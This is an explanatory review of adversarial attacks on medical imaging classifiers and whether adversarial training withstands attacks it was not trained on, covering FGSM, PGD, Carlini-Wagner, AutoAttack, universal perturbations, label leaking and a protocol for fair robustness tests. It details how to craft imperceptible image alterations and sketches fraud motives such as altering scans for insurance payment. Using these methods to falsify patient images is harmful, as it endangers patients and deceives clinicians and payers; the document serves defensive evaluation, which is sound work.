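# Do adversarially trained medical imaging models withstand attacks they were not trained on?

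## How medical images are attacked and what "unseen attack" can mean

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model misread it, without changing the correct reading. The alteration can be too faint for a radiologist to notice. Researchers first described the effect in ordinary photographs, and by 2018 they had reproduced it in chest X-rays, retinal photographs, skin-lesion images and brain scans. The best-known remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer produces such images, labels them correctly and trains the model on them. The resulting hardened model usually does much better on altered images of the kind it trained on.

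Whether an adversarially trained model does better on other attacks depends on the attack. An attacker can rerun the original attack on the new model, use a different algorithm, or alter the image in a way that training didn't cover. All three can be called "unseen attacks", but they differ considerably in difficulty.

### A chest X-ray classifier, its loss and its pixels

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built a model that is a useful running example. They took X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall) or "no finding" from the public ChestX-ray14 collection and split them by patient into training and test sets. They then fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs, to tell the two groups apart. For each X-ray, the network computes two raw scores, one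 per class, and converts them into probabilities that add up to one.

The loss measures how wrong those probabilities are. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class $y$. If a film shows a pneumothorax, a probability of 0.9 for pneumothorax gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. In training, the developer computes how the loss changes with each of the network's weights, written $\theta$, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each pixel of the image $x$. These slopes, one per pixel, form the gradient $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$. A positive entry means that brightening that pixel increases the loss.

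Without a restriction, the attacker could paint over the lung, so a perturbation limit ε caps how much the image can change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the three common ways to measure the change: the number of pixels changed ($L_0$), the Euclidean distance between the two images ($L_2$), and the largest change to any single pixel ($L_\infty$). Medical studies mostly use $L_\infty$. An 8-bit grey image has 256 levels, so ε = 1/255 lets every pixel change by up to one grey level. A threat model states this limit and what the attacker may know.

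Changing every pixel by one grey level can alter a model's output because the small changes add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. If an image has $n$ pixels and the weights have average size $m$, an attacker who moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so moving each by one grey level, or 1/255 of the pixel range, shifts the total by about 197 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and if all the weights are equal in size, it typically shifts the total by less than the size of one weight. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen,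 and the success of their attack supports this.

### The main attacks

That attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full allowance:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The slope at the original film may be a poor guide to the slope a few grey levels away. Projected gradient descent, PGD, therefore takes many small steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

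$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The projection Π keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack, starting it from a random point within this limit. BIM and I-FGSM, which appear often in medical papers, are closely related attacks. PGD had a 100% success rate against the pneumothorax classifier of Finlayson and colleagues, according to the review of the field in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues).

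Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and searched for the smallest change that works. Their attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

where δ is the alteration and $f$ is zero or less exactly when the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. To hide a pneumothorax, $f$ can be the amount by which the "pneumothorax" score exceeds the "no finding" score. The constant $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a successful one, and the attacker finds a good value by repeated halving of the search range. They built the method to test a defence called defensive distillation, which had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded on every image. One trap for readers of results tables is that Mądry and colleagues, among others, put the Carlini-Wagner objective inside PGD with a fixed ε and label that "CW" too. It is a different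 procedure, and the two sets of numbers don't compare directly.

These attacks all have settings, and a badly chosen step size makes a defence look stronger than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the evaluator to tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with a step size of 2ε and halve it when progress stalls. The third, FAB, searches for a nearby point across the model's decision boundary, and the fourth is the Square attack. Croce and Hein tested over 50 published models with AutoAttack and in nearly every case found lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported, by more than 10% for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence.

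AutoAttack needs some care on a two-class X-ray model. One of its PGD versions uses a loss that depends on how the class scores rank. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest as $s_1, s_2, s_3$ and so on, the basic form of that loss for a correctly classified image is

$$-\frac{s_1 - s_2}{s_1 - s_3}$$

The denominator of AutoAttack's difference-of-logits-ratio loss uses the third-highest class score, and the targeted version in the standard battery also uses the fourth. A pneumothorax classifier outputs only two scores, so the evaluator has to replace that component. A paper that reports "AutoAttack" on a two-class medical task should state what replaced it.

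*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that uses no gradients. It first adds thin vertical stripes to the image, each lighter or darker by ε, the largest change allowed. It then repeatedly picks a random square, shifts its brightness up or down to the limit, and submits the image to the model. It keeps the change if the correct class's score falls relative to the highest-scoring other class. The squares get smaller as the search continues. Because the attack needs only the model's output scores, it still works against a defence that only makes the gradients useless.

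A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it as a pattern $v$ within a size limit that changes the model's label on at least a chosen share of all images. To find one, they go through a set of sample images. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, they add the smallest extra change that succeeds, then shrink the total back inside the limit. With a cap of 10 grey levels, the patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new photographs, depending on the network. Such a pattern would appeal to someone attacking a hospital's model because they could compute it once and reuse it for later patients.

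### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish attackers who receive the scores from those who receive only the final decision, which is harder to exploit. In a transferred attack, the attacker makes the images on a substitute model, without access to the target. These images often work on the target too. A universal pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on one network changed more than half of the labels on each of the five others they tried.

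Papers use the names for these attacks inconsistently. Mądry and colleagues call transferred attacks "black-box". Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, call them "no-box" and keep "black-box" for attackers who can query the target. They also use "grey-box" for an attacker who had full access while training an image generator and no access afterwards, whereas Ghamizi and colleagues use it for one who has the target's dataset but not the model.

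### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote down what adversarial training should achieve:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

$S$ is the set of alterations that the threat model allows. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed alteration of this film that does the most damage given the current weights, and the developer solves the outer minimization by finding weights for which even that alteration does little harm. On-the-fly adversarial training approximates the formula by running PGD against the current model at every update. Goodfellow and colleagues had done the same with FGSM and described it as continually renewing the supply of adversarial images.

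Fixed-set adversarial training solves the inner problem once, usually for the undefended model, and then lowers the loss only on those stored images. Because the images stay fixed as the weights change, training does not penalise errors that the updated model makes elsewhere in $S$.

### Four tests that "unseen" can refer to

| Test | Model attacked to make the images | Algorithm | Alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
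| Stored | Undefended | Training attack | Within the training limit |
| Regenerated | Hardened | Training attack | Within the training limit |
| New-method | Hardened | A different one | Within the training limit |
| New-type | Usually hardened | Any | Outside the training threat model |

The stored test is a transfer attack, since its images were crafted against the undefended model as a substitute for the adversarially trained one. It is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who has access to the adversarially trained model, and a simplified version of the X-ray classifier shows how weak that evidence is.

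Suppose the model's output depends on just two regions of the film, A and B. On one film with a pneumothorax, its margin in favour of the right answer is 3, and a negative margin means a missed diagnosis. The attacker may brighten or darken each region by one unit. In the undefended model, changing region A by $a$ and region B by $b$ moves the margin by $3a + b$, so the best attack darkens both and lowers the margin to 3 − 4 = −1. The developer stores that image and trains on it. Say that training leaves the margin on the clean film at 3, but the same changes now move it by $a - 3b$. The margin on the stored image is now 3 − 1 + 3 = 5, higher than on the clean film. Rerunning the attack on the retrained model darkens A and brightens B, which lowers the margin to −1 again. The model is as vulnerable as before, even though it classifies the stored image correctly.

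Real networks show the same gap, even after on-the-fly training. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network correctly classified 86.0% of images that had been generated by running seven-step PGD on a normally trained copy. When they ran PGD on the adversarially trained network itself, accuracy fell to 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with 20.

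A regenerated test can also overstate a model's robustness, because the training attack may be bad at finding the errors that remain. Suppose the developer of the X-ray model trained it with FGSM. Following the hardened model's slopes at the clean film may no longer cause an error, even though some combination of changes within the limit still hides the pneumothorax. PGD can find that combination because it recalculates the slopes after every small step. On handwritten digits, FGSM training cut the error rate of a network built by Goodfellow and colleagues from 89.4% to 17.9% on fresh FGSM images. The error rate was slightly higher, 19.6%, on images made with the original network, so the stored test isn't always the easier one. Three years later, Mądry and colleagues trained digit networks on FGSM images with a similar limit and found that the networks had no robustness against PGD.

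Stored, regenerated and new-method tests all draw their images from the same set $S$. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attack can only give an upper bound on robustness, and that a lower bound requires a proof. The best estimate is therefore the lowest accuracy that any competent attack produces. Readers can sometimes spot a weak attack from its results. When Ghamizi and colleagues raised the limit ε on alterations in their chest X-ray experiments, one measure of accuracy under attack rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. Every alteration allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so a perfect attack would have done at least as well with the larger limit. They suspected that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space.

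Suppose the X-ray model survives every attack anyone can find within two grey levels. An attacker then adds a smooth shadow, like a slightly uneven exposure, that darkens one corner of the film by twenty levels. A radiologist still reads the film the same way. The min-max formula did not cover such images, so even a perfect solution to it gives no guarantee against this attack. The survey by Dong and colleagues lists a roughly similar attack on X-rays that uses a "bias field", a smooth variation in brightness, and another attack that uses visible watermarks. An attack that exceeds the training limit also counts as a new type. The digit network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at ε = 0.3, lost accuracy sharply just beyond that value.

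### New patients and new hospitals are a separate matter

Medical papers also use "unseen" for patients, scanners or hospitals absent from the training data. A model can do well on such data and still do badly under attack. In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned three networks to classify skin lesions and tested them on patients the networks had not trained on. MobileNet's accuracy was 80.0% and Inception V3's was 71.0%. Under a mix of attacks, largely transferred from one network to another, MobileNet's accuracy fell to 56.4%, below Inception V3's 64.1%.

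A model's accuracy under a fixed attack depends on where the images come from. Ghamizi and colleagues attacked a model trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health with 25-step PGD at ε = 1/255. Its accuracy under attack was 13.8% on X-rays from the same collection, 34.4% on those from CheXpert, another American collection, and 3.3% on those from PadChest, a Spanish one. Some of this difference may reflect how accurate the model is on each collection without any attack. If a study changes both the hospital and the attack, its results can't show which caused a drop in accuracy.

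### Success rate and AUC

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack changes the model's answer, but studies disagree about which images to count. Suppose an X-ray model reads 90 of 100 films correctly, and an attacker changes its answers on 45 of those 90 but not on the ten it misread. Counting only the 90 films the model first read correctly gives a success rate of 50%. Ghamizi and colleagues define the rate as one minus the accuracy under attack, which gives 55%. The "fooling ratio" of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues is the share of all images whose predicted labels change, which gives 45%.

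The choice of which images to count as successful attacks matters most when the model was already inaccurate. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) counts every image that the model misclassifies after the alteration. The study tested seven networks on four medical datasets, using weights learned from everyday photographs with no medical fine-tuning, and reports 100% success against the transformer networks on CheXpert. Networks that never learned the task would misclassify many of those X-rays without an attack, so the 100% figure is weak evidence of how effective the attacks are.

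AUC, the area under the ROC curve, avoids the need for a cut-off between "diseased" and "healthy". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased film gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance and 0 means a perfectly reversed ranking. An attacker who knows the correct labels can push AUC below 0.5, for example by lowering a pneumothorax film's score from 0.8 to 0.2 and raising a healthy film's from 0.1 to 0.7, which reverses their order. Ghamizi and colleagues recorded an AUC of 0.41 for one of their models under attack. AUC would not change if an attack lowered every film's score by the same amount, because the ranking would stay the same, but such an attack could still push every pneumothorax film below the clinic's cut-off.

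### Who would do this?

Finlayson and colleagues argued that people have a financial motive to attack medical images. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate they cite put medical fraud as high as $272 billion in 2011. They expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before they pay. A clinic could then alter images to get paid, an insurer could alter them to refuse payment, and a drug trial's sponsor could alter scans to bias results measured by a model. Swapping in another patient's X-ray would be simpler, but X-rays are nearly as individual as fingerprints, so a hospital can check them against the patient's earlier ones. An adversarial alteration leaves the patient's identity intact. They also thought medical models were technically vulnerable. Medical images are taken in standard positions, so an attacker doesn't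 have to account for the changes in light and angle found in street scenes. Many medical models are also built from the same few public networks, which helps attacks designed on one model work on another.

Ghamizi and colleagues object that in practice an attacker will not have a particular hospital's model and data. Of the 16 peer-reviewed chest X-ray studies they collected, only five tested an attacker with less than full access. Dong and colleagues also consider query-only and transferred attacks the most realistic, though they take the danger seriously. The objection is a good one against white-box scenarios, which assume full access, but it is weaker against a forger who practises on a public network and submits the result. Finlayson and colleagues' point about shared architectures concerns this second kind of attacker. Their payment scenarios, however, were predictions about how insurers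 and regulators would come to use algorithms.

Some reasons for testing don't depend on there being a real attacker. Ghamizi and colleagues accept white-box attacks as a measure of the worst case. Paschali and colleagues concede that adversarial images may never occur in naturally acquired data, but use them as a stress test to distinguish models that perform similarly on ordinary images.

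## What a model learns from a stored set of adversarial images

In a methods section, "adversarial training" can mean training on new adversarial images made at every step or training on a fixed set. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes the first method. *Safe Breast Cancer Diagnosis Resilient to Mammographic Adversarial Samples* (Hao, Arefan and colleagues) describes training on "a set of adversarially generated samples", which could mean either. A model can learn different things from the two methods, so anyone judging a claim of robustness should first find out how the developer made the training images.

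Hao and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh trained a network to distinguish mammograms showing cancer from benign or negative ones.

| What to look for | What the mammography paper reports |
|---|---|
| Source model | The network in training, according to the formula |
| Moment of generation | During training, according to the formula |
| Attack | PGD with seven steps |
| Perturbation limit | 0.01 in training, 0.0001 in testing |
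| Share of adversarial images | None, half or all, in separate experiments |
| Refreshing | At every update, according to the formula; the text gives no schedule |

Three of the six answers are based on a min-max formula, but the training code is better evidence. The images are fresh if the training loop calls the attack, and stored if it reads altered images from a folder. Hao and colleagues published their code, so readers can check it.

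The test attack's limit, 0.0001, is a hundred times smaller than the training attack's. *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Hao, Arefan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, explains that the small test limit keeps the alterations invisible. But if the pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one grey level in an 8-bit image, and rounding would erase the alteration when the attacker saved the file. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained at a single limit, ε, became robust only at that ε, so they drew a new value at random for each image.

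The share of adversarial images in training can matter more than the choice of defence. On a public Chinese collection of mammograms, Hao and colleagues found that an undefended model had an AUC of 0.649 on clean images and 0.415 under attack. Training only on adversarial images gave 0.455 on clean images and 0.437 under attack, while an even mix of clean and adversarial images gave 0.678 and 0.663. The weight of adversarial images in the loss matters too. Kurakin and colleagues made half of each batch adversarial but gave those images a relative weight of 0.3, so they contributed 23% of the total weight.

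### The fixed-set objective

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the undefended model and α the weight on clean images. Fixed-set adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\alpha L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + (1-\alpha) L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i^0, y_i)\right], \quad \delta_i^0 = \arg\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta_0, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

With the same mix of clean and adversarial images, the min-max objective is

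$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\alpha L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)\right]$$

Real attacks only approximate either maximum. More importantly, the stored perturbation $\delta_i^0$ depends on the old weights $\theta_0$, not on the weights $\theta$ that training is adjusting. Once the developer has computed it, the altered film is one more labelled image. Because $\delta_i^0$ is only one of the alterations in $S$, the loss on it cannot exceed the worst-case loss.

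On-the-fly training also treats the perturbation as fixed when computing each update. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that with FGSM, gradient descent doesn't account for how the attack will change when the weights change. But on-the-fly training then recomputes the perturbation, so it is out of date by only one update, whereas a stored perturbation gets further out of date until training ends.

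### Two features and three sets of weights

The two-region film in the previous section showed that a model can get a stored adversarial image right and still be as vulnerable as before. A second small example gives a formula for the worst case and includes a set of weights that withstands the attack.

Suppose a model classifies chest X-rays using two features. The first is a strong sign of pneumothorax, such as the visible edge of the collapsed lung, and the second is a faint texture that tends to go with the disease. The label $y$ is +1 for pneumothorax and −1 for a healthy film, and the average film in class $y$ has features $y\mu$, where $\mu = (1, 0.2)$. The model takes a weighted sum of the features, with weights $w$. Multiplying that sum by $y$ gives a score that is positive when the model is right. On the average film of either class, the score is $w\cdot\mu$.

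The attacker may move each feature by up to ε = 0.3. Moving feature $i$ by $\delta_i$ changes the score by $w_i\delta_i$, and the most harmful choice is $\delta_i = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which costs $\epsilon|w_i|$. Adding up the features gives

$$\min_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} w\cdot(\mu+\delta) = w\cdot\mu - \epsilon\|w\|_1$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the same penalty for logistic regression.

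| Weights | Clean film | Stored attack | Regenerated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 10), undefended | 3.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| (1, −2) | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The undefended model relies on the faint texture. Each class is only 0.2 from zero on that feature, and the attacker can shift it by 0.3, which is enough to reverse its sign. The stored adversarial film is (0.7, −0.1). A model with weights (1, −2) classifies both the clean film and the stored one correctly, but a fresh attack that lowers the first feature and raises the second produces (0.7, 0.5), which the model scores at −0.3 and misclassifies. A model with weights (1, 0) gives the texture no weight, and no allowed attack lowers its score below 0.7.

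For a linear model, the gap between the stored score and the regenerated one is 2ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights that have changed sign. Only the second weight changed sign here, so the gap is 2 × 0.3 × 2 = 1.2. If no weight had changed sign, the stored attack would still be the worst one. Deep networks have no such exact formula, because their gradients differ from film to film.

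In this example, with the first weight held at 1, a model classifies the clean and stored films correctly if its second weight is between −5 and 7, but it withstands every allowed attack only if that weight is between −1.4 and 7. Training on the stored film therefore rules out the original fault, a second weight above 7. It still allows weights between −5 and −1.4, which leave the model vulnerable to at least one allowed attack.

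A stored set allows weights in that range, but training won't necessarily end up there. The average cross-entropy loss on the clean and stored films is 0.39 for the weights (1, −2) and 0.36 for (1, 0), so the fixed-set objective barely favors the second. With regenerated attacks, the losses are 0.65 and 0.36. In an example this simple, logistic regression trained for long enough would settle near the ratio 7 to −1, which is safe. Only tests on real networks can show how often they end up with a fragile solution.

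### Why developers still store attacks

The main reason to store adversarial images is to save computation. A pass means running an image forward through the network and working the gradients back. Ten-step PGD needs ten passes per image. Suppose a model trains for 100 epochs, or runs through the training set, using a clean and an adversarial copy of every image.

- A fixed set costs 10 + (100 × 2) = 210 passes per image.
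- On-the-fly training costs 100 × (10 + 2) = 1,200 passes per image.

Training on the clean images alone would take 100 passes. If that takes a day, training on the fixed set takes about two days and on-the-fly training takes twelve. A developer who doesn't yet have an undefended model to attack must also train one, which adds 100 passes to the fixed-set total.

The gap in computation can be wider for teams that fine-tune. Hao and colleagues adjusted only the last convolutional layer and the fully connected layers of a public network. An ordinary update to those layers can compute gradients for just the last few layers, but generating an attack requires computing them all the way back to the pixels.

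Stored images are also convenient. Any training program can read them, including a commercial one that doesn't let the user change the training loop. A radiologist can inspect them before training starts, and two teams can compare defences on identical files. These are good reasons to keep a stored set for checking and comparison, but they don't affect how robust the set makes a model.

### Refreshing in rounds and reusing perturbations

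A developer can rebuild the set periodically. Doing so every ten epochs in the calculation above takes (10 × 10) + 200 = 300 passes, a quarter of the number that on-the-fly training needs. The result depends on whether the developer keeps the old images. In the two-feature example, the second round of attacks produces the film (0.7, 0.5). If the developer discards the first attacked film and trains on the clean film and the new one, the original weights (1, 10) fit both, with scores of 3 and 5.7, so the model can return to them. If the developer keeps both attacked films, the only values of the second weight that fit all three films are those between −1.4 and 7, which are exactly the robust ones. Two rounds are enough in this example because there are only two features. An X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels, which can be changed in far more combinations than any archive could hold.

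Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, worked with a network that detects faint objects in CT scans of a plastic test body. They repeatedly retrained it on attacks made from its previous version and saw no gain in robustness. They then switched to on-the-fly training with α = 0.5. The evidence from the repeated retraining is weak because they call the experiments preliminary, give no figures and don't say whether each round kept the earlier images.

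Developers can also save work by keeping each image's perturbation from one epoch to the next and improving it a little each time. One new step per epoch takes 100 × (1 + 2) = 300 passes. This works well if the most damaging perturbation changes slowly. If it reverses, a pixel that the attack had darkened by ε must change by 2ε to become brighter by ε. That takes eight epochs with one step of ε/4 per epoch, while ten-step PGD with the same step size can do it within a single epoch. The developer must also flip or rotate the saved perturbation whenever the training program flips or rotates the image, or the pattern will be applied to the wrong pixels.

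Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, provide a way to measure how far out of date a perturbation is. For an altered image $x'$ made from $x$, with the gradient $g$ of the current model's loss at $x'$, they compute

$$c = \epsilon\|g\|_1 - (x'-x)\cdot g$$

The first term is the most that any allowed alteration could add to the loss if the slopes stayed constant, and the second is what the current alteration adds. When $c$ is zero, no other allowed alteration would raise the loss further if the slopes stayed constant. If the loss in the two-feature example is the negative of the score, the stored attack on the weights (1, −2) gives $c$ = 1.2, which equals the gap between the stored and regenerated scores. On a deep network, $c$ only describes the slopes near the altered image, so a more damaging alteration may exist elsewhere even when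 $c$ is low. But computing $c$ takes one pass per image, and a developer could use it to decide when to rebuild a set.

Wang and colleagues also found that strong attacks matter most late in training. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, they got a more robust model by replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. This suggests using less computation on attacks early in training and more at the end. A set made once, before training, has the opposite pattern, because its images are best matched to the model at the start and may be worst matched when the weights settle. However, Wang and colleagues generated their FGSM images during training, so the experiment doesn't show that stored images would work as well early on.

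### Ensemble adversarial training

Stored attacks have one advantage over fresh ones, because the network being trained cannot influence how they are generated. This advantage led to a well-known method in 2017. Researchers working on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, found that multi-step attacks took too much computation for training, so they used single-step attacks such as FGSM. A network can lower its loss on fresh single-step attacks either by becoming robust or by changing its weights so that a single step no longer finds the harmful direction. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that existing models had changed in the second way.

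Tramèr and colleagues' remedy was to take some of the attacks from other networks whose weights stayed fixed. The network in training can't weaken those attacks by changing its own gradients. The attacks in each batch came from either the current network or one of two or three pre-trained ones. They noted that a developer could compute the pre-trained networks' gradients once for the whole training set, although they didn't do so themselves.

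They tested one large network against attacks transferred from models that had played no part in its training. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 16 grey levels. The worst of them caused a 44.4% error rate on the undefended network. Training on the network's own fresh single-step attacks cut this to 34.5%, and ensemble training cut it to 27.0%. The error rate on clean images was about 20% in all three cases. Ensemble training won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, in which attackers could not see the models.

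The gain was limited to that kind of attacker. Ensemble-trained networks did slightly worse against single-step attacks on their own weights, and multi-step attacks on those weights still succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues' theory bounds the error under a future transferred attack only if that attack isn't much stronger, on average, than the ones in training. Ensemble training may still be useful protection for a hospital whose model stays private. Using several source models is also different from using several attack methods, which is an option later, as the defence is developed.

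### When the attack pattern gives away the label

With the weights (1, −2), the small X-ray model scored 0.9 on the attacked film and 0.6 on the clean one. The attack failed because it raised the score instead of lowering it. The stored attack lowers both features on every pneumothorax film and raises both on every healthy film, so the direction of the change indicates the label. The negative weight on the second feature turns that change into evidence for the right answer.

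Kurakin and colleagues saw this on ImageNet and called it label leaking. They trained a network on fresh FGSM images, and it correctly classified 76.6% of clean photographs but 86.2% to 88.7% of photographs altered by FGSM. FGSM uses the true label to choose the alteration, and they concluded that the network had learned to recognise the alterations. The effect disappeared with multi-step attacks, or with a single step towards the class the network rated least likely. They recommended against testing with FGSM based on the true label.

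The single-step remedy for label leaking, which moves an image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, does less for a two-class medical model. With two classes, this is the same as moving away from the predicted class, which is usually the true label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also suggests that hiding the label isn't enough. It reports leaking even from attacks that never used the true label, and argues that this can happen to any network trained on single-step images. Whether or not an attack uses the true label, if accuracy is higher on attacked images than on clean ones, the test is probably measuring recognition of the attack.

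Carey's *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks* describes a more extreme case, from a talk at the 2023 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America about the Pittsburgh group's work. Some of the attacks used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, an earlier paper by the group, describes such attacks. One GAN inserted cancerous regions into negative mammograms, and another removed them from positive ones. According to Healthcare in Europe, the diagnostic model in that study called 42 of 44 cancer images negative after the GAN had altered them.

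| Training | AUC on clean images | AUC on GAN-altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.668 | 0.461 |
| Routine adversarial training | 0.412 | 0.999 |
| Label-independent data augmentation | 0.630 | 0.637 |

The model had an AUC of 0.999 on altered mammograms but did worse than chance on real ones, so the high score can't reflect skill at finding cancer. Shandong Wu, the group's leader, attributed the score to label leakage. This could happen if altered images kept the patient's original label, so that every image with an inserted tumour was labelled "healthy" and every image with a removed tumour was labelled "cancer". A model could then score almost perfectly by detecting which GAN altered the image, or by treating visible signs of cancer as evidence of a healthy patient and their absence as evidence of cancer. The second possibility would also explain the AUC below 0.5 on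 clean images.

The group's fix, label-independent data augmentation, is meant to stop the synthetic images from revealing the label. It made the two AUCs almost equal, but the AUC on clean images was 0.038 lower than with ordinary training. Carey's report lacks the detail another team would need to repeat the procedure.

The GAN figures also rest on that news report. The papers by Hao and colleagues describe the other half of the talk, in which the group used PGD, and some of the numbers for that half differ between sources. For the group's PGD defence, Carey gives an AUC of 0.637 under attack, while the workshop paper by Hao and colleagues gives 0.678. *Novel method aims to stop white-box, black-box attacks on AI diagnosis models*, Carey's preview of the talk, gives the undefended model's AUC under PGD as 0.415, while the later report gives 0.588. Discrepancies of this size are too small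 to explain the leakage result, but the exact values are provisional.

GAN-altered mammograms also don't fit neatly into the definition of an adversarial image, which requires the correct reading to stay the same. Once a GAN has removed the visible tumour, a radiologist who sees only that image may reasonably call it negative, even though the patient has cancer. A model that still classifies the image as cancer must be using something else, possibly a subtler sign of disease in the surrounding tissue or a trace left by the GAN.

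## Running the same attack again on the hardened model

A model can pass a test that reuses perturbations computed for another model, even if it has had no adversarial training. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) trained seven standard networks, without adversarial training, on skin lesions, chest X-rays and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. They computed universal perturbations for one network, Inception V3, and tried them on the other six. On chest X-rays, the perturbation changed 81.7% of Inception V3's answers but only about 10% of the other networks' answers, on average. On OCT scans, the figures were 70.2% and about 2%. New perturbations computed for each of the six networks changed between 49% and 78% of their answers on X-rays and between 50%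 and 73% on OCT scans.

A developer who stored the Inception V3 attacks and then switched to an ordinary DenseNet would therefore see most of them fail, even though the DenseNet has no defence. Stored attacks should carry over better to a hardened model that was trained starting from the undefended model's weights, because the two models are more similar. But some of the improvement on stored images may still come only from the change in weights. Regenerating the attacks on the hardened model removes that part, because they are computed from the new weights.

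### How to run the test

1. Freeze the hardened model and put it in the mode that the hospital will use. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, should be off both when the attack computes gradients and when the model classifies the results.
2. Copy the training attack's settings, including the loss, the number and size of the steps, ε and the scale of the pixel values. Only the weights under attack should differ.
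3. Run the attack on patients the model didn't train on. For a universal pattern, compute it on the training patients and score it on the held-out ones, as Hirano and colleagues did.
4. Attack the undefended model with the same settings on the same held-out patients. Keep these images, because they are also the stored test.
5. Report five numbers: both models' accuracy on clean images, the undefended model's accuracy under attack, and the hardened model's accuracy on the stored and the regenerated images.

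The undefended model's accuracy under attack is the baseline. If the hardened model scores about the same on regenerated images, adversarial training has not helped against an attacker who has the new weights, even if the model does well on the stored images. If it scores lower, training has made the model more vulnerable.

*Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps* (2026) uses nearly this design for a network that reads handwritten digits. It tests the hardened network on both fresh attacks and attacks made from the original network, but the network was trained against PGD and is tested with FGSM. Each medical study below leaves out at least one of the five numbers.

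### Breast tissue images, known and new

Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues came close to reporting both tests in *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024). They used microscope images of breast tissue with and without cancer. Their model was VGG16, a public image network, followed by a small block of fully connected layers. They attacked it with FGSM, BIM and PGD, added the resulting images to the training data, and retrained only the fully connected block.

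They separated "known" adversarial images, which they had computed before building the defence, from "new" ones, which they computed on the defended model. The defended model resisted 90% of the known images, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 85.1% to 84.3%. They write that new images "can be generated without much difficulty", but they give no success rate. Without that remark, a reader would conclude that the defence stops 90% of attacks and lowers accuracy by less than one point.

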